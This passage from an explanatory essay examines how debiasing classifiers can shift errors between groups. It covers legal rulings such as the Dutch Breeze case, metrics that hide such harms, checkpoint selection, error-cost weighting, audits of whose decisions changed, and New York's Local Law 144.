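The closest ruling on a debiased system comes from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose decisions resemble court judgments but are advisory. The dating app Breeze suspected that its matching algorithm showed dark-skinned users less often than light-skinned ones, and in 2023 it asked the Institute whether it could change the algorithm. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) explains the decision in detail.

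The Institute ruled out direct discrimination because Breeze's algorithm had no access to users' photographs or ethnicity. The algorithm learned from users' profile texts and likes, and most users were light-skinned. If people tend to prefer partners of their own ethnicity, it would predict fewer matches for dark-skinned users and show them less often. The Institute accepted this account and found indirect discrimination. Because Breeze had offered no justification, the Institute said the company had to correct the algorithm.

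Breeze also asked whether raising dark-skinned users' chances of a match would count as positive discrimination. The Institute said it would not, because the change would give those users a more equal position rather than a privileged one. This reasoning supports the argument that correcting a biased system is different from granting a preference.

In this decision, the Institute did not have to decide how to treat a correction that made recommendations worse for light-skinned users. It judged a proposed correction and relied on Breeze's own assumptions instead of measuring the algorithm's effects. In February 2025, it ruled that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm that showed Dutch women mainly adverts for "typically female professions", as Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. That ruling did not address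 the side effects of correcting bias.

The court cases above concern tests, admissions policies and decisions by human managers. A court judging a debiased classifier would have to decide whether training a model with group labels is more like designing a fair test, as Kim's argument suggests, or more like adding points to an applicant's score.

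## How to test for unequal error costs

To find out which groups debiasing harms, a tester has to measure each group's errors before and after it. The figures researchers usually publish can improve even when one group, or every group, gets worse results. The tester must also decide how to weigh one kind of error against another, and check which people's outcomes changed.

### What the usual figures hide

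The earlier invented example has 10,000 people, 9,500 from the majority group and 500 from the minority group. In this example, a developer can choose between the original classifier and three debiased versions.

| Classifier | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 60% | 95.2% | 60% | 37 points |
| Version A | 93% | 85% | 92.6% | 85% | 8 points |
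| Version B | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| Version C | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% | 0 |

The original has the highest average accuracy but misclassifies 40% of the minority examples. Worst-group accuracy is the same for A and B, so it doesn't reflect the eight more points that the majority loses under B than under A. The gap is zero for both B and C, although C is less accurate than the original for both groups.

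Real classifiers can close a gap in this way. In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) trained a network on US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. It predicted a high income for men 26 percentage points more often than for women. A method that rewrites the data to remove information about gender cut the difference to half a point, but the new classifier predicted a high income for only 0.5% of people, when 24% actually had one. Its AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.50 among women and from 0.83 to 0.51 among men, so within each gender it ranked people no better than chance. Overall accuracy fell only from 80.6% to 76.6%, because a program that predicted a low income for everyone would be right 76% of the time.

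Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested a method that gives each group its own threshold to equalise error rates. On four census prediction tasks, it narrowed the gap between combinations of race and sex by 8.7 points but lowered accuracy by 13.3 points. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the shares of positives and negatives classified correctly, fell by 5.7 points even though the method optimises it. It also fell for the worst-off combination, by 3.2 points.

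A worst-group figure also does not show which group did worst. If a classifier's accuracy goes from 97% to 70% on the majority group and from 60% to 90% on the minority group, its worst-group accuracy rises by ten points while the majority loses 27. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, when each group had its own threshold, the group that was most often worst was worst in only 30–41% of evaluations, compared with 25% if the four groups had been worst equally often.

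### How the choice of model distorts results

During training, developers save copies of a network, called checkpoints, and later choose one to report. Seo and colleagues, who developed BiasEdit, show how much this choice matters. In one test, they trained a network to tell dogs from cats on images in which fur colour always matched the species. Earlier studies had reported only minority accuracy for this dataset, and had picked the checkpoint with the highest minority accuracy on the test set. Seo and colleagues compared that way of choosing with ordinary validation, which picks the checkpoint that does best on held-out images like the training images.

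| Method | Ordinary validation, majority / minority | Best minority checkpoint, majority / minority |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.3% / 20.0% | 93.5% / 25.8% |
| SelecMix, which blends pairs of images | 72.3% / 32.4% | 29.0% / 81.0% |
| BiasEdit | 96.9% / 59.0% | 94.4% / 69.0% |

Ranked by the 81.0% alone, SelecMix would be well ahead of BiasEdit, but that checkpoint classifies only 29% of the majority images correctly. With two classes, that is far below the 50% expected by chance, so the network had probably learned to answer the opposite of what the fur colour suggested. Picking a checkpoint by its test score also inflates the result, because the tester keeps whichever one happened to suit those test images.

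Ordinary validation has the opposite fault. Held-out images that resemble the training data contain few minority examples, so the best-scoring checkpoint may be one that relies on the shortcut. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, propose choosing by the harmonic mean of the two accuracies:

score = 2 × majority accuracy × minority accuracy ÷ (majority accuracy + minority accuracy)

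In the 10,000-person example, the harmonic mean is 2 × 0.97 × 0.60 ÷ 1.57 = 74.1% before debiasing and 2 × 0.93 × 0.85 ÷ 1.78 = 88.8% after it. The ordinary mean rises from 78.5% to 89%. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower accuracy, so very high accuracy for one group cannot make up for very low accuracy for the other. Of the two SelecMix checkpoints, the one with more unequal accuracies has the higher ordinary mean (55.0% against 52.3%) but the lower harmonic mean (42.7% against 44.7%).

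Lee and colleagues compared choosing models by average validation accuracy with choosing them by the harmonic mean of majority and minority accuracy, averaging the results over standard training and eight debiasing methods. On a version of Waterbirds with 5% minority images, choosing by the harmonic mean raised minority accuracy from 42.8% to 61.1%. Their figures for the whole test set imply that majority accuracy fell from 89.9% to 84.0%. The harmonic mean doesn't show such a loss, and it is the same whether the majority has 93% accuracy and the minority 85% or the reverse, so a tester should publish both accuracies beside it.

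All these criteria become unreliable when the minority is small. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true minority accuracy of 80%, and the validation set has 50 minority examples. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 90%. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) recommends tuning for the average loss when validation data are scarce, because the worst-group loss varies too much by chance. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found that, with many groups, choosing by the average of the three worst groups gave better worst-group test accuracy than choosing by the single worst group.

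### A procedure for testing

A test that avoids these problems could run as follows:

1. Define the groups before training. Include groups based on the shortcut and the label, and groups of people whom the decisions affect, with combinations such as race and sex.
2. Train the standard classifier and the debiased one several times each, with different random seeds, and test them all on the same held-out data.
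3. For each group, report the number of positives and negatives, the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the calibration error, before and after debiasing, with confidence intervals.
4. Vary the strength of the debiasing and the decision threshold, and plot the whole trade-off between the groups.
5. Compare the result with simple baselines, such as balanced resampling and a moved threshold, at the same overall rate of positive decisions.
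6. Repeat the test on data from another site, since a model that is fair in one hospital may not be fair in the next.

The groups used for testing can differ from the groups used for debiasing. Alloula and colleagues found that balancing the data by the two groups that showed a gap could be worse than doing nothing, but a tester still has to measure that gap.

Confidence intervals show which changes are too large to be explained by sampling error. With 9,500 majority examples in the test set, an accuracy of 93% has a margin of error of about half a point, so the four-point loss in the example is well outside it. With 500 minority examples, an accuracy of 85% has a margin of about three points, and with 50 examples the margin is about ten. Error rates are calculated from even fewer cases. If 50 of the 500 people in the minority have a disease, the false negative rate is calculated from those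 50 alone.

Repeated training runs show how much the results change by chance. Tomar looked at cases where a method had narrowed a gap by race or by sex by at least one point. In 69.9% of them, the gap between combinations of race and sex widened or accuracy fell for the worst-off combination. But the rate was 55.0% between two runs of standard training with different seeds, which also changed the sample of data. An auditor who had trained each model only once would have attributed much of this random variation to debiasing.

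Testing a debiasing method at a single strength can mislead because majority and minority accuracy don't change together. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) increased the strength of its debiasing method from 0 to 2 on Waterbirds, CelebA and a third image dataset. Average accuracy fell throughout, while worst-group accuracy generally peaked at about 1. Beyond that peak, stronger debiasing lowers average accuracy without improving worst-group accuracy. A tester should therefore publish both accuracies at every strength tested, not only a one-number summary such as robust coverage.

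Standard training belongs among the baselines because it is hard to beat when the shortcut is weak. Lee and colleagues tested classifiers that tell young faces from old ones, with gender as the bias attribute. When minority examples made up 20% of the training data, minority accuracy fell from 92.9% under standard training to 81.4% under the debiasing method Learning from Failure. Majority accuracy, inferred from the figures for the whole test set, fell from 98.0% to 85.8%. The gap between the groups narrowed from 5.1 to 4.5 points, so the method would look successful if judged only by the gap.

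Methods' accuracies are also comparable only if the methods make positive decisions equally often. Goethals and colleagues tested one method that predicted a high income for 0.5% of people in the census records and another that predicted it for 39.3%. An employer with a fixed number of jobs could use neither without adjustment. Once each classifier has a threshold that selects the same number of people, any remaining difference in accuracy comes from whom it selects. For toxicity classifiers, BPSN and BNSP avoid the problem by comparing scores directly.

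### Weighing one error against another

In the 10,000-person example, debiasing removes 125 minority errors and adds 380 majority errors. It therefore lowers total cost only if a minority error costs more than 380 ÷ 125 = 3.04 times as much as a majority error. If the minority's true accuracy after debiasing could be anywhere from 82% to 88%, this break-even ratio could be anywhere from 2.7 to 3.5.

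The ratio of minority to majority error costs depends on who uses the classifier. With 5,000 people in each group, debiasing would add 200 majority errors and remove 1,250 minority errors, so it would lower the total cost if a minority error cost more than 0.16 times as much as a majority error.

Anyone who chooses a model by a summary score is already using such a weight. The next table shows how many extra majority errors offset one fewer minority error under each score.

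| Score used to choose the model | Majority errors accepted per minority error removed |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 1 |
| Mean of the two group accuracies | 19 |
| Harmonic mean, starting from 97% and 60% | About 50 |
| Worst-group accuracy, while the minority is behind | No limit |

The weight of 19 is the ratio of the group sizes. Few developers who report these scores would defend the weights if asked.

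An evaluator can also weight errors by type instead of by group. Suppose the 380 extra majority errors are 300 false positives and 80 false negatives, and the 125 errors removed from the minority are 25 false positives and 100 false negatives. Debiasing then adds 275 false positives and removes 20 false negatives overall. It lowers total cost if a false negative costs more than 13.75 times as much as a false positive, even if each type of error costs the same in both groups.

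Such a ratio is plausible in some fields. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) cites two estimates for bankruptcy prediction, where a false negative means that an auditor judges a failing company solvent. A false negative costs about 35 times as much as a false positive in one estimate, and 10 to 50 times as much in the other.

A cost ratio also determines the best threshold, as long as the classifier is well calibrated. If a case has probability *p* of being positive, leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a false negative, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − *p* times the cost of a false positive. The classifier should flag the case when *p* exceeds

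cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If a false negative is three times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 0.25. If a false positive is ten times as bad as a false negative, it is 0.91. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) concludes that if each kind of error is as bad in one group as in the other, both groups should have the same threshold.

Medical researchers use this relation in a measure called net benefit, which *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains. A doctor who treats anyone with at least a 10% risk accepts nine false positives for each true positive. Net benefit is the share of patients who are true positives, minus *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) times the share who are false positives, where *t* is the risk threshold for treatment.

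Suppose a test finds 80 sick people among 1,000 patients in the better-served group and gives 180 false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.080 − 0.180 ÷ 9 = 0.060. After debiasing, it finds 75 and gives 270 false alarms, for a net benefit of 0.045. The group's loss is equivalent to finding 15 fewer sick people with no change in false alarms.

Net benefit works for comparing two classifiers on one group, but not for comparing two groups. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) points out that a policy of treating nobody scores zero in every group, however common the disease is. The paper proposes a version that accounts for disease prevalence and lets the threshold and the treatment effect vary between groups.

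How much weight to give each type of error is a value judgement that no calculation can settle. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) notes that common software weights both errors equally by default, and that keeping the default is also a value judgement. *Fairness On The Ground* says the people who set a product's goals and policies should choose the weights. It notes that in cancer treatment both errors harm the same patient, whereas in content filtering they harm different people.

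The people who bear the errors should have a say in how they are weighted, because a company that filters content is not directly harmed by either kind of error. Whoever sets the weights should do so before seeing the results, since some choice of weights can justify almost any outcome. Giving more weight to errors in one group needs a reason, such as greater harm from each error or priority for people who are worse off. It may also create legal problems by treating groups differently, which weighting by kind of error would avoid.

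### Whose decisions changed

Debiasing affects more people than the net change in errors shows. The 380 extra majority errors could result from a much larger number of changes, some adding errors and others correcting them, as in this invented breakdown.

| Group | Wrong before, right after | Right before, wrong after | Net change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 220 | 600 | +380 |
| Minority | 150 | 25 | −125 |

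Here debiasing changes the result for 995 people and newly misclassifies 625 of them, including 25 members of the group it was meant to help.

In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) propose five questions for such an audit: how many decisions changed, in which direction, what happened to the overall acceptance rate, who was affected, and which subgroups the classifier still treats unfairly. They trained debiased models on five datasets and tuned them to similar accuracy and fairness. In every case, of the people whose decisions at least one method changed, fewer than 9% had their decisions changed by every method. A developer who chose between the methods by their scores would unknowingly be choosing which people to affect.

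Repeated runs of the same method can also affect different people. On census income data, adversarial training changed 11.6% of decisions in an average run, but only 4.2% of people had their decision changed in all ten runs. A method that flips the least certain predictions changed decisions for the same 11.2% of people in every run.

Retraining a classifier changes some of its predictions at random, which makes it harder to tell whom debiasing itself harmed. For example, if retraining the original classifier newly misclassifies 200 majority members, debiasing did not cause all 600 errors in the table. An auditor could retrain both the original and debiased classifiers several times and look for people whom the original nearly always classifies correctly and the debiased version nearly always misclassifies.

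Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining knock-on effects of bias mitigation*, train a decision tree to describe the people whose outcomes got worse. The tree could produce a readable rule, such as "applicants over 50 without a degree". They report that every method they tested harmed some people solely because of the debiasing. This doesn't follow, because they compared the debiased decisions with the true labels instead of the original classifier's decisions, and so also counted people whom the original had already misclassified.

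On census data, they counted 10.7% of people as worse off under one method. The original classifier was already wrong about 15.7% of people, and the method lowered its accuracy by only about one point. For several methods, the decision tree also failed to identify any harmed people correctly. The idea is still useful if the auditor trains the tree on people whose decisions changed from right to wrong.

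Whether a method mostly grants favourable decisions or takes them away shows how it closed the gap between groups. In an example by Suárez-Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas, in *Transparency and Proportionality in Post-Processing Algorithmic Bias Correction*, a correction changed 174 of 1,320 decisions and cut the gap in favourable decision rates between two groups from 31 percentage points to 7. All 136 changes in one group were from favourable to unfavourable, and all 38 in the other were the reverse. About 17 of the 24 points therefore came from taking favourable decisions away, and about 7 from granting them. Suárez-Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that such counts do not show whether the new decisions were more accurate, so an auditor should also compare the new decisions with the true outcomes.

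An auditor should also check whether debiasing changed the order of people within each group. Lipton and colleagues' group-blind hiring rule changed it by rewarding long hair. Goethals and colleagues measure such changes with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of people who kept their order minus the number who reversed it, all divided by the total number of pairs. If two neighbours in a ranking of five swap places, nine of the ten pairs keep their order, and tau is (9 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.8. An unchanged ranking has a tau of 1, and an unrelated one has a tau near 0.

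On the census records, tau among women was 0.78 after adversarial training and 0.002 after the method that predicted a high income for almost nobody. On data about law students, one method almost reversed the ranking, with a tau of −0.76. Separate thresholds keep tau at 1, and so does a method that flips randomly chosen decisions within each group, because tau compares scores and the flips don't change them. An auditor therefore needs to check the decisions as well.

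Reordering people within a group can improve the ranking. Adversarial training raised AUC from 0.81 to 0.83 among women and from 0.83 to 0.84 among men, so the new order was better for both. Goethals and colleagues prove that when the original scores already rank the members of each group correctly, a separate threshold for each group is enough to reach the best fair decisions. Reordering is therefore justified only if there is some reason to think the original order was wrong, such as biased records that underrate women with career breaks more than other women.

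### Reporting requirements and the cost of group data

New York City has one of the more detailed reporting rules. According to Tomar, its Local Law 144 has since 2023 required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. The audit must give impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, along with the data source and the number of people whose category is unknown. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

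These ratios would not show whether debiasing had harmed a group. A tool that selects 10% of men and 10% of women has an impact ratio of 1, even if it picks the men carefully and the women at random. The ratios also describe a single version of the tool, so an audit that reported only these ratios would not show what changed when the developer debiased it.

Voluntary standards such as model cards, short documents that describe how developers tested a model, call for more detail about performance. Tomar proposes nine items that every fairness audit should report. Three of them are in no existing standard that Tomar knows of: whether two supposedly different methods make identical predictions, how much the results change when the auditor reruns the audit, and which group is worst off and how often that group changes. Tomar has not tested the list with regulators.

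In the UK, a policy that puts a protected group at a disadvantage must be "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Suárez-Ferreira and colleagues suggest that counting the decisions that a correction changes could help a court judge whether the correction meets that standard.

All these tests require data on who belongs to which group, and most institutions lack complete records. Some never collected the data, some people decline to give it, and some records contradict each other. Tomar simulated this problem by hiding some group labels from the debiasing methods, and found that this changed the recommended method less often than rerunning the audit did. But Tomar used the complete labels to measure the results, so the finding does not mean that an auditor can manage without them.

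Labelling only the test data costs much less than labelling a whole training set, but it is still expensive for small groups. To measure an accuracy of about 85% to within three percentage points, an auditor needs roughly 540 people from the group. If the group makes up 5% of the population and the auditor samples at random, that means asking nearly 11,000 people for their details. Measuring a false negative rate of 15% just as precisely takes roughly 540 group members who are actually positive. If one group member in ten is positive, the auditor would need to ask nearly 110,000 people.
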